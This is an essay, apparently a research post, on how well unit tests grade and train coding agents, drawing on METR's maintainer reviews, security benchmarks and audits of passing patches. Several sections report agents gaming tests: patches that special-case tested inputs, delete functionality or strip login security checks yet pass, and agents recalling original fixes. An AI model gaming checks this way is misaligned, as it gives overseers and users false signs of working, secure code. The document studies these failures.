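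These biases can persist even when the tasks don't depend on existing software. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) presents a pipeline called SWE-Playground, in which language models invent whole projects, split them into tasks and write the tests. The models' instructions rule out graphical interfaces, because automated tests work best with programs that read and write text. They also rule out open-ended or subjective goals, documentation and deployment (putting a program into service). Finally, they exclude simple applications that mainly store and edit records, a category that probably includes the time-sheet program.

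The narrow range of tasks is only partly due to which projects can be installed. *The Verification Horizon* describes a general pattern in which researchers rewrite tasks to suit the verifier, drop those that are hard to grade automatically, or grade only some aspects of the result.

### What developers ask an assistant to do

The same paper describes a rare large set of real requests, which the Qwen Team collected from 125,528 sessions in which senior engineers at its own company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The engineers asked it to fix bugs, build features, refactor code and design systems. The published analysis counts the engineers' reactions but not the kinds of task, so it can't show what share of the work was refactoring, for example. It does show how the requests unfolded and what went wrong.

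A session contained 4.3 user messages on average. An engineer might ask for a duration field in the time sheet, see it appear in the wrong view, ask the assistant to move it, and then mention that people also type `2h`. A test-derived task gives the model one statement and grades one final patch, so it leaves out the later messages in which the engineer discovers what is missing.

To gauge the engineers' satisfaction, the researchers had a model, Qwen-Plus, label each message as a reaction to the assistant's previous answer. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Neutral often meant that the engineer moved on to the next request. The researchers told the model to choose neutral when in doubt, so the true share of negative reactions may be higher. The model separately recorded whether each complaint was fair, since an engineer can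 reject work that followed the instructions.

Among the negative reactions, 56.6% concerned execution errors, such as faulty code or wrong commands, where the assistant understood the request but carried it out badly. Another 21.1% concerned misunderstandings. Execution errors are the kind of failure that tests are best at detecting, which is encouraging for training with tests, but unit tests would not necessarily have caught all of them. For example, a button that does nothing when clicked is an execution error, and many projects have no test for their buttons.

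Misunderstandings are harder to train away with tests. A model that misreads the statement of a test-derived task fails and gets no reward, so it learns something about reading carefully. But that statement has already been filtered for clarity or written by a model to match the tests, and the engineer's message went through neither process. Multiplying the two percentages shows that misunderstandings account for about 4% of all reactions and execution errors for about 11%. So most messages led to neither problem, or at least not to one that the engineer noticed before moving on.

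These figures come from one company, whose experienced engineers probably describe what they want better than most people do, so I expect more misunderstandings among beginners. A model did the labelling, and I trust the order of the two categories more than the exact shares.

Coding is also only part of a developer's job. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which active coding took up 15% of developers' working time. People use coding assistants for some of the remaining 85%, such as design and debugging.

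### Which requirements a unit test can express

A web page's code can run without errors and still produce a page that nobody would want to use, so a pass or fail result can miss much of what matters in web development. The Qwen Team wrote checklists of what a good solution needs for 671 web development tasks, with an average of 25.9 items each. Functionality made up 37.7% of the items and content 19.0%. Visual quality, layout and ease of use together made up 35.5%.

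The table below extends this to other kinds of requirement, using the time-sheet program as the example. The last column is an estimate based on how the collections admit tasks, not a count of tests in real projects.

| Requirement | Example | Can a unit test express it? | Do the grading tests check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | `1h30m` gives 90 | yes | usually |
| Error handling | `soon` raises a `ValueError` | yes | often |
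| No damage to existing behaviour | `format_duration` still works | yes, where a test exists | usually |
| Better structure | one shared definition of an hour | hardly, since results stay the same | rarely |
| Performance | a year of entries loads within two seconds | partly, since timings vary | rarely |
| Security | text in a form cannot alter the database | yes for a known attack, no for all attacks | rarely |
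| Migration and configuration | the program works with a new database server | partly, if the server is available | rarely |
| Appearance | the weekly table fits on a phone | hardly, without displaying the page | rarely |
| Accessibility | a blind employee can fill in the form | partly, for instance that each field has a label | rarely |
| Usability | a new employee can correct a mistake unaided | no | no |
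| Vague request | "make entering hours less annoying" | only after somebody decides what it means | no |

The first three rows cover a large and valuable part of programming. Most of the others can be checked automatically to some extent. A program can load a page in a browser and click through it, and a scanner can look for known security problems. But these verifiers differ from unit tests and have their own weaknesses, and a collection that grades with the tests from an ordinary pull request doesn't include them.

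The difference between what these tasks can test and what they do test matters most for security. A developer who fixes a vulnerability will often add a test for that attack, and the pull request can then become a good task. But every other task also has to be done securely. A developer who adds a search box to a time sheet should make sure that search text can't alter the database, even if the request was only about finding old entries. The tests will typically check only that the search finds those entries.

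### Does the training carry over to other work?

Training on a narrow set of tasks can teach skills that apply to other kinds of software work. Somebody who repairs bugs in unfamiliar projects has to find the relevant code, run programs, interpret error messages and make a change without breaking anything else. These skills are also useful for a migration. On this view, it hardly matters that the training set contains few migrations, as long as its tasks exercise the shared skills.

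There is decent evidence that skill in one programming language carries over to others. Chen and colleagues trained a model on 500,000 successful attempts at SWE-Universe tasks. Its score rose from 50.3% to over 61% on SWE-bench Verified, which is in Python, and from about 31% to over 46% on SWE-bench Multilingual. They take the second result as proof that the diversity of languages matters. It may, but they did not train a comparison model on Python alone, so the gain could also come from the amount of training. Both benchmarks consist of resolving issues, which is what the model was trained to do.

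Zhu and colleagues tested models on SWE-bench Verified and on two benchmarks that cover other kinds of work. In SWT-Bench Lite, the model writes a test that reproduces a reported bug, and in Commit-0 Lite, it rebuilds a library from scratch. They compared a model trained on SWE-Playground with models trained on SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. All started from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from 2024. The numbers are percentages of tasks solved.

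| Training set | Successful or recorded attempts | Resolving issues | Reproducing bugs with a test | Rebuilding libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 20.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | about 3,300 | 34.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | about 5,000 | 40.2 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 31.2 | 18.1 | 10.4 |

Training on SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made the model several times better at resolving issues, but its ability to write a test for a bug fell by about two thirds. These skills are closely related, and a developer who can fix a bug can usually write a test that demonstrates it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such training sets encourage models to overfit to a narrow kind of task, and the results for these two sets support that conclusion.

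SWE-smith doesn't fit that conclusion. Its tasks also involve repairing bugs in existing projects, yet the model became better at writing tests. All four training sets also produced small gains in rebuilding libraries. Training on narrow tasks can therefore harm a related skill, but it doesn't always. Something other than the kind of task must explain part of the difference, perhaps the attempts themselves. Attempts from SWE-Playground averaged 39,121 tokens, compared with 18,377 for SWE-Gym and 13,795 for R2E-Gym, and a larger share of their commands ran something.

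A second experiment, with the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model, keeps more of these factors constant because all of its data come from SWE-Playground. The data consist of 704 attempts: 280 at building parts of a project, 213 at resolving issues, 183 at reproducing issues with tests and 28 at rebuilding a library. Zhu and colleagues trained the model on different parts of this mixture.

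| Training data | Attempts | Resolving issues | Reproducing bugs with a test | Rebuilding libraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Building projects only | 280 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Resolving issues only | 213 | 11.0 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Both of these | 493 | 11.0 | not given | not given |
| Everything | 704 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 8.5 |

Training only on attempts at resolving issues made a model slightly better at rebuilding libraries but no better at writing tests. Adding 280 attempts at building projects to the 213 at issues left the score for resolving issues at 11.0%. Adding another 211 attempts, nearly all at writing tests, raised that score to 17.0%. The amount of data can't easily explain the gain, since the first addition was larger. Practice in demonstrating bugs seems to help a model repair them, which makes sense because a repair usually begins with reproducing the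 problem.

This is the best argument for a broader mix of tasks, because it applies even to someone who cares only about resolving issues. But the evidence comes from one small model, with 7 billion parameters, and one set of training data. At this size, the scores for writing tests are so low that a few tasks decide the ranking. A stronger model may already have the skills this one lacked.

New features are another gap that researchers have begun to fill. *SWE-Dev* contains 14,000 training tasks and 500 test tasks in which a model adds functionality to a large existing project. The projects' developers wrote the tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, solved 22.45% of the hard test tasks when given three attempts at each. After fine-tuning on the training tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well as GPT-4o on the hard test tasks. So unit tests can be used to train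 models on feature work. But the model was trained and tested on the same kind of task, so this result does not show whether training on features also makes a model better at fixing bugs, or the reverse.

SWE-Flow's tasks lie somewhere between the two. The model writes missing functions, as it would for a feature, but it doesn't decide where the main ones belong or whether the project needs them. SWE-Flow reports results only on its own benchmark, so the effect of training on these tasks is unknown for either kind of work.

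A direct test of this concern would train copies of one model on equal amounts of SWE-Flow tasks, mined issues or feature requests, then give each copy the same refactorings, migrations and interface changes. None of these studies does that. Badertdinov and colleagues did not train a model on SWE-rebench V2 because a convincing run in so many languages would have needed much more computing infrastructure. Benchmarks exist for speed and for tasks with images, and Zhu and colleagues name two of them as a next step. Their three current benchmarks all grade the model by running tests, so they can show that training carries over from one testable kind of work to another, but not to the kinds of work in the lower half of the table of requirements.

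## Would developers accept code that passes the tests?

In an open-source project, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, must read and approve a change before it is merged. Maintainers check that the tests pass, but they also consider whether the change fits the rest of the code and whether they want to look after it for years. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared this kind of review with test results.

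### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified: scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (testing). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

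The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. METR removed leftover debugging files and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, giving a main reason.

The main analysis counts a patch as rejected if it fails the hidden tests, without a maintainer's review. This would underrate the models if good patches often failed the tests, so the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

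Reviewers also disagree, so METR had the maintainers review 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68%. METR treats this as the best achievable result and divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so 34% becomes 50%.

After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7), compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that, of all the models' patches, about 58% passed the tests and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

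There is good evidence that the gap exists. It appears in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest, and scores still fall by about half if a patch only has to be more than 80% of the way to mergeable. The gap's size is less certain than the standard error suggests. With only 47 human patches, chance could move the 68% baseline by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't account for this. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would exaggerate the gap. Even if the true baseline were 55%, the gap would be about 16 points.

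### What the maintainers objected to

METR sorted the rejections into failures of core function, damage to other code, poor code quality and a remainder without a documented reason.

A better test could have caught most failures of core function, where the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs. Often one more input would have exposed the mistake, such as `2h` for the version of `parse_duration` that cannot read it.

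Better tests could also catch much of the damage to other code. SWE-bench takes its tests from the test files changed in the original pull request, so a patch can pass them and still break a distant part of the project, even when an existing test in another file would have caught the problem. Running the whole test suite would help where it covers the damaged code.

Functional tests can't catch a fault that affects only code quality, because two patches that always behave the same way get the same result. Suppose an agent adds a spreadsheet import to the time-sheet project and copies the pattern for durations into the new function instead of calling `parse_duration`. Every duration imports correctly, but a maintainer would still object to having the same rule in two places. A linter, a program that checks code for style and common mistakes, can enforce formatting and some project rules, but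 it usually can't check whether a design suits the project.

The mix of these problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. They accepted barely more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although many more of Opus 4's patches failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. Code quality can therefore improve from one model to the next even though the benchmark's tests do not measure it.

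### One attempt, and older models

The agents submitted one patch and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. An agent asked to call `parse_duration` instead of copying it might make the change in a minute.

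The review was also not fully realistic, because the issues were old and the maintainers had no access to the automated checks that usually run alongside a review. All the patches came from one agent program, and the newest model used, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, co-author Joel Becker expects even a tenfold gap to close quickly, because he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months.

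METR's data do not show whether the gap between test scores and merge rates is closing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, which would suggest a widening gap, but with a standard error of 5.5 the difference is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Among only the models that led the field at release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap narrowed.

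METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes when its code was scored by the tests and 8 minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. Both figures depend on extrapolation because the benchmark has few long tasks, so I would not rely on the exact ratio.

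### The smaller study of 2025

METR's *Research Update* (2025) had already compared what it called algorithmic and holistic scoring on larger changes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis. The human patches for these issues averaged over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 sample, and took developers 1.3 hours on average.

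The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 patches, one per task, and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one still got the core function wrong.

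Four patches are too few for a reliable rate, and METR had no human patches for comparison, so it is unclear how strict its reviewers were. Missing tests alone don't explain the result, though, because every patch had at least three kinds of problem. METR estimated that the four passing patches each needed at least 15 more minutes of work, and 26 on average. If that rough estimate is right, they would have saved a developer time as drafts.

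Mature libraries also have unusually high standards, and a small internal program may need much less documentation. METR considers it possible but unlikely that some of these standards will matter less once AI systems do most of the maintenance, because the standards tend to be useful as a project grows.

### Code that works but is open to attack

Security is easier to measure than code quality, because researchers can run functional tests on a patch and then attack the same code. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from Python projects. A developer had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which a later change fixed. They removed the feature and had an agent write a request describing only what the feature should do. The best agent on the functional tests, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote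 working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them.

In one task, the agent had to write the password-checking function for Django, a Python framework for websites. The secure version takes about the same time whether or not an account has a usable password. The agent's version returned immediately when there was no usable password. It still gave the right answer, so a test that only compares return values would pass, but an attacker could use the difference in response time to find out which usernames exist.

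Newer models pass more functional tests, but most of their code is still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (October 2026), Wu, Ge and colleagues tested six recent models on 450 tasks made from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. The specifications never mentioned security. The models passed the functional tests on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. The most secure model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on 25.1% of tasks.

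The researchers then gave four of the models the same tasks with one extra sentence asking that the implementation also be secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. The numbers are percentages of all tasks.

| Model | Works | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1 | 87.6 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 21.3 | 38.2 |
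| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3 | 91.8 | 22.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6 | 70.4 | 18.0 | 19.1 |

Three of the models could evidently write safer code than they did by default, with almost no loss of function. Even with the reminder, though, most tasks had no secure solution. Hints helped less in SusVibes, where naming the exact type of vulnerability raised Claude 4 Sonnet's score for working and secure code only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

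The six models wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts when the potential vulnerability was a memory error, but in only 0.7% when it was the exposure of confidential information. Wu and colleagues point out that checking for memory errors is part of writing the code well. Deciding which data to withhold requires thinking about who will use the program, and the specification did not cover this.

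One of their examples is a Java program that imports archives of settings. Kimi-K3 compiled its solution, wrote its own tests, extended them from 27 to 33 checks and fixed a bug, but it tested only whether the program functioned correctly. The solution passed all 14 hidden functional tests and failed all four security tests, because a malicious archive could make the program create objects of the attacker's choosing.

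These percentages do not describe ordinary programming, since every task comes from a known vulnerability. They also don't show that agents are less careful than people, because the human developers' earlier version was insecure in every SusVibes task. The newer benchmark has a possible conflict of interest, since some of its creators work on Alibaba's Qwen team and used Qwen3.8-Max to help write the tests and specifications. That model ranked in the middle of the models tested.

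Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, runs an extended version of SusVibes. With the same agent program, Claude Code, the share of working solutions rose from 45.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the share that were also secure rose from 6.1% to 10.6%. With either model, only about one working solution in seven was secure. GPT-5.5, in another agent program, Cursor, later produced solutions that were both working and secure on 23.5% of tasks. Compagna (2026), writing for the company, reported that some scores for newer models had been too high, partly because agents recalled the projects' original fixes, but that the overall gap between working and secure solutions remained after a correction.

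Wu and colleagues' experiment can't show whether training on tests caused this pattern, though they suggest it as a possible cause. The experiment measures patches from finished models, which differ in many ways besides their training rewards, and it doesn't compare any of them with a copy trained without tests. The models also learned from human code that contains the same vulnerabilities, which could produce the gap by itself. Both METR studies are also limited in this way. They show which faults a passing verdict leaves undetected, but not whether training on such verdicts makes those faults more common.

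Training aimed at security can reduce the problem. *SecureVibe* (2026) reports a method that trains models to plan for security risks and test for them. The method raised the share of secure solutions by 6.9 points on BaxBench, a benchmark of web applications, and by 11.5 points on SusVibes. Functional performance also improved, by 4.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that making code more secure need not make it work less well, but it doesn't explain why the models wrote insecure code before the training.

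### Costs that appear later

Slow code can also pass functional tests, and there is much less evidence about how often this happens. For example, a time-sheet report might find overlaps by comparing every entry with every other entry. That takes three comparisons for the three entries in a typical test, but about 50 million for 10,000 entries. A test with a time limit and enough data would catch this. The studies above do not measure speed separately, but in an audit of failed attempts, Wu and colleagues found slow algorithms among the characteristic faults of Qwen3.8-Max, a current model.

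Poor structure often causes problems only when somebody changes the program again. If the developers later let `parse_duration` accept days, the copied pattern in the spreadsheet import will still reject them. A benchmark that grades one patch ends before any such change. METR's maintainers could anticipate such problems, but nobody followed the patches through later changes to see whether the maintainers were right.

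The closest evidence is about security. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents identical tasks in projects whose existing code was either secure or insecure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, insecure existing code lowered the success rate by an average of 35.4 percentage points across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate fell from 91.0% to 42.0%. A solution counted as successful if the project could be built and one known attack failed, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the code did its job.

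A second experiment did test whether the code worked. Agents wrote web applications in a project that already contained unrelated ones. Insecure existing applications lowered the share of solutions that were both working and secure by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no existing applications, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. This effect is much smaller, presumably because the agents did not need the existing code to do the task.

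When Sun and colleagues asked agents to review their own vulnerable code from the C and C++ tasks, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases, so even a simple request for a review could catch many flaws that pass the tests. If a flaw remains, agents can copy it in later code. But each agent made only one change, so the experiment shows how flaws could spread, not how fast a project declines over many changes.

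### Tests were never meant to replace review

A programmer could reply that none of this is a fault in the tests, because developers use them for quick checks and rely on colleagues to judge the rest. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, describes a similar division of labour. Tests and linters give feedback within minutes, reviewers judge broader qualities over minutes to hours, and reverted changes or customer complaints reveal problems after days or weeks.

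I think the reply is right about software teams, but it doesn't justify reading a benchmark score as the share of issues a model can resolve, because the benchmark doesn't include a reviewer. A training reward based only on test results also leaves out the reviewer.

Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks are misaligned with how people now use agents, and they make three complaints. First, a score depends on the agent program as well as the model. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8% depending on the program. Second, tests written for one reference solution can penalise equally good alternatives. Third, a single score for the whole system doesn't show which part needs improvement.

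The second complaint bears most directly on review. Gorinova and colleagues say that hidden tests "grade only local behaviour" and can't assess abstractions or how well a change fits the project's architecture. They want benchmarks to check conditions that any good solution should meet, such as reusing existing code, but admit that stating these conditions precisely enough for an automatic grader is the hardest open problem. They consider a reference solution a reasonable standard when a task has only one sensible solution, but say that developers also ask agents to design interfaces and choose between architectures.

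Their argument about what tests omit agrees with METR's findings. I am less sure that SWE-bench Verified often penalises valid alternative solutions, since METR's small check found only one such issue in 27, though people had screened that benchmark for this problem. All six authors work at Tessl, a coding-agent company, and they cite its evaluation methods as steps in the right direction.

They also cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests that agents wrote in 61,000 repositories. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, below the scores of over 70% that leading models reached on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and maintainers can decline a good patch that they don't want.

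A reward that ignores code quality does not automatically favour bad code, even though a benchmark that ignores it gives a misleading score. If a clean patch and a messy one both pass, GRPO gives them the same reward. Training would push towards messy or insecure code if such code passed more often, for example because a strict security check sometimes rejects an input that a functional test uses.

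## How often do the tests give the wrong verdict?

Researchers in automated program repair faced this question before language models could write patches. A tool such as GenProg made many small changes to faulty code, such as deleting or copying statements, and kept any version that passed the tests. Its developers then counted the bug as fixed.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) checked the patches that three automatic patch generation tools had produced. Most of the patches didn't pass the tests, and the tools had accepted them only because the scripts that ran the tests contained mistakes. The overwhelming majority were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality. If a test fails because a function crashes, removing the code that crashes can make the test pass, and the other tests still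 pass unless they need the missing result. The researchers then built a repair tool that could only delete functionality, and it found at least as many correct patches as the earlier tools.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) gave repair tools one set of tests and judged the repaired programs with another. The repairs were unlikely to increase the share of the second set that passed. If a program already passed most tests, a repair was as likely to break something as to fix it. Novice programmers also overfitted to their tests, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

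These error rates don't apply to language models, because GenProg didn't use bug reports. The method still applies, though. To find out how often tests are wrong, someone has to judge the same patches using evidence from outside those tests.

### The same tests can produce good or bad data

Suppose that a task's tests accept 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. How many of the passing patches are wrong depends on how many of the attempts were correct to begin with. If $p$ is the share of correct attempts, then

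$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.10\,(1-p)}{0.95\,p + 0.10\,(1-p)}.$$

The table works this out for 1,000 attempts by a stronger and a weaker model.

| | 400 attempts correct | 100 attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches that pass | 380 | 95 |
| Wrong patches that pass | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong share of all passes | 14% | 49% |
| Correct patches that fail | 20 | 5 |
| Correct share of all failures | 3.6% | 0.6% |

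The tests are equally good in both columns, but nearly half of the passing patches in the second column are wrong. A collection of tasks therefore has no single false positive rate. The rate rises when the model is weaker or the tasks are harder, which is when researchers most need the tests to sort good attempts from bad ones.

In practice, false negatives cluster in particular tasks. A test that requires the words "invalid duration", for example, fails almost every correct solution that uses other words, and it has no effect on any other task. False negatives look harmless in the last row only because the calculation spreads them evenly over all tasks.

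### Wrong patches in training data

Rajan audited the 5,016 successful attempts on which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned their SWE-smith model. He recovered the patch from 3,973 of them and set aside the 280 that matched the reference fix. He then took one of the remaining patches for each task in 12 repositories. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote scripts that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and marked which of them the issue described. Running the scripts on both the patch and the reference fix showed where their results differed.

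Of the 873 patches with a usable result, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case that the issue describes. A model then reviewed those 169 and classified 60 as wrong (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless, for instance because the results were in a different order, and 18 as undecided. A second model, which was not given these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 but classified another 32 as wrong. The share of patches judged wrong is therefore 6.4% if both models must reject a patch and 10.5% if one rejection is enough.

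Some of the wrong patches have serious faults. One makes a program load only 400 of its 589 lexers (components that split source code into parts). Another removes security checks from a login service, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. A few check for the tested inputs and handle them as special cases, which is closer to deliberately exploiting the tests.

Rajan repeated the audit on attempts from R2E-Gym. Of 485 patches, 16.7% differed from the reference fix on a case in the issue, and the reviewing model classified 5.4% as wrong. In a third set, NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, he found 9 wrong patches among 384, or 2.3%, under a stricter review. Eight more patches had failed one of two screening models and received no further review. Counting them all as wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%. In two of the nine cases, the tests checked only unrelated work that the developer had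 included in the same pull request, so a patch could pass without addressing the issue at all.

The rate was much higher on SWE-Gym, where Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected 1,854 different passing patches by a 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, and counted 26.1% as false positives. They had already removed tasks whose tests reject correct fixes. A patch counted as a false positive only if Claude and GPT models both labeled it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something, by giving the same output for the original code and the reference fix but a different output for the patch. One patch to pandas, the data analysis library, passed every test but ignored an argument called `into`.

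This definition covers different faults from Rajan's. Such a script detects damage to behaviour that worked before, but not a fix that leaves part of the bug in place. Rajan counted a patch only if it went wrong on a case that the issue describes, so he would usually miss damage elsewhere. Neither rate includes all the wrong patches, and part of the difference between 6.9% and 26.1% comes from counting different faults. The patches were also written by different models, which matters for the reason the table above illustrates.

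The SWE-Gym results don't follow that table closely, though. Zhang, Xu and colleagues grouped the tasks by how many of eight attempts passed, and 19% to 36% of the passes in each group were false positives. Based on the table, we would expect a larger difference between easy and hard tasks. Real tests probably don't accept a fixed share of wrong patches, because models make different kinds of mistakes on different tasks.

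Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, audited tasks instead of patches. They first repeated the usual check for admitting a task on 21,099 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE, and 17,861 passed it. In 1,652 of the others, the reference fix did not make the tests pass when they were rerun.

An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B then wrote two kinds of patch for each surviving task and graded them with the same program that computes the training reward. One kind contained a mistake that a competent programmer might make after reading only the issue. The other was correct but implemented differently from the reference fix. A wrong patch passed on 5,351 tasks (30.0%), and a correct patch failed on 3,143 (17.6%). Each task received only one verdict, so a task with both faults counts once.

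A SWE-rebench V2 task shows how strict the agent was. The issue suggests that Amaranth, a library for designing computer chips, rename `EnumMeta` to `EnumType`, as Python has done. The patch added one line that makes the new name refer to the old class, and it passed all 20 tests. It is wrong in that it doesn't rename the class. But a user who imports `EnumType` gets a working class, so this error matters much less than the missing security checks in Rajan's example.

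In Scale-SWE, a model writes the issue from the tests. Liu and colleagues had to add a missing requirement to only 11.8% of the Scale-SWE issues they kept, compared with 26.6% for SWE-rebench V2. Yet a wrong patch passed on 35.5% of Scale-SWE tasks and 21.8% of SWE-rebench V2 tasks. Writing the issue from the tests seems to make it match them without making the tests more thorough. The collections differ in other ways, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

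The 30.0% could be too low, because the agent may have missed wrong patches that would pass. It could also be too high, because it relies on the agent's own records of what it tried, and nobody reran the patches to check them.

### Wrong passes on benchmarks

The best-known benchmark audits are of SWE-bench. PatchDiff runs each passing patch alongside the reference fix to find differences, while UTBoost and SWE-ABS add new tests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that a fifth of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified fail the SWE-ABS tests.

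Tests written in advance catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore had an auditing agent, based on GPT-5.5, read each passing patch and write new tests for it. The agent lists the requirements in the task statement, looks for any that the patch may violate, and writes a test for each suspected violation. The test must pass on the reference fix and fail on the patch. A second agent then checks whether the task statement requires the tested behaviour, without using the reference fix to decide.

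They applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 (34.4%). The rates varied widely.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE supplies most of the attempts and four fifths of the refutations. Without it, the overall rate would be 18.6%. Its high rate is surprising because its tasks and tests were all written from scratch to avoid the weak tests that come with pull requests. But its tasks are also longer and have more requirements, so there are more chances for a patch to miss one.

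Some of the refutations are hard to doubt. One SWE-bench Pro task is to make Navidrome, a music server, record the image files that belong to each album and store their paths in a new database column. The only grading test checks that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the scanning code but not the step that creates the column, so the program can't save what it finds. Navidrome's own database tests fail on this patch, but the benchmark doesn't run them.

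The overall rate is less certain than this example. Rajan audited 1,344 passing patches from the five highest-scoring models on a later version of DeepSWE and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong, whereas Yao and colleagues found 43.5%. The two audits found differences from the reference fix about equally often. In Rajan's, 542 patches (40%) gave a different result on a requirement that the task states. Nearly all of the disagreement between the audits came from how models judged what those differences meant.

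Yao and colleagues counted a patch as wrong if it failed a single valid test. Rajan first kept only the 47 patches that two screening models both considered wrong. A stricter review then confirmed that 12 of those were wrong, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. He describes his count as a lower bound. The first step alone discarded 495 patches that differed on a stated requirement, including any that only one model considered wrong, so his 0.9% is probably far too low. Yao and colleagues' 43.5% may still be too high, because a difference on a stated requirement can be trivial.

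### Correct patches that fail

To prove a false negative, an auditor has to produce a correct patch that the tests reject. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did this for SWE-Gym. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review every check in the fail-to-pass tests of 2,001 tasks and flag any that could reject a correct patch. If either model flagged a check, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the issue but differed from the reference fix in the disputed detail, and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 tasks (55%), the tests rejected a patch that at least one of the models judged to be a reasonable reading of the issue. Both models made that judgment in 963 of these tasks.

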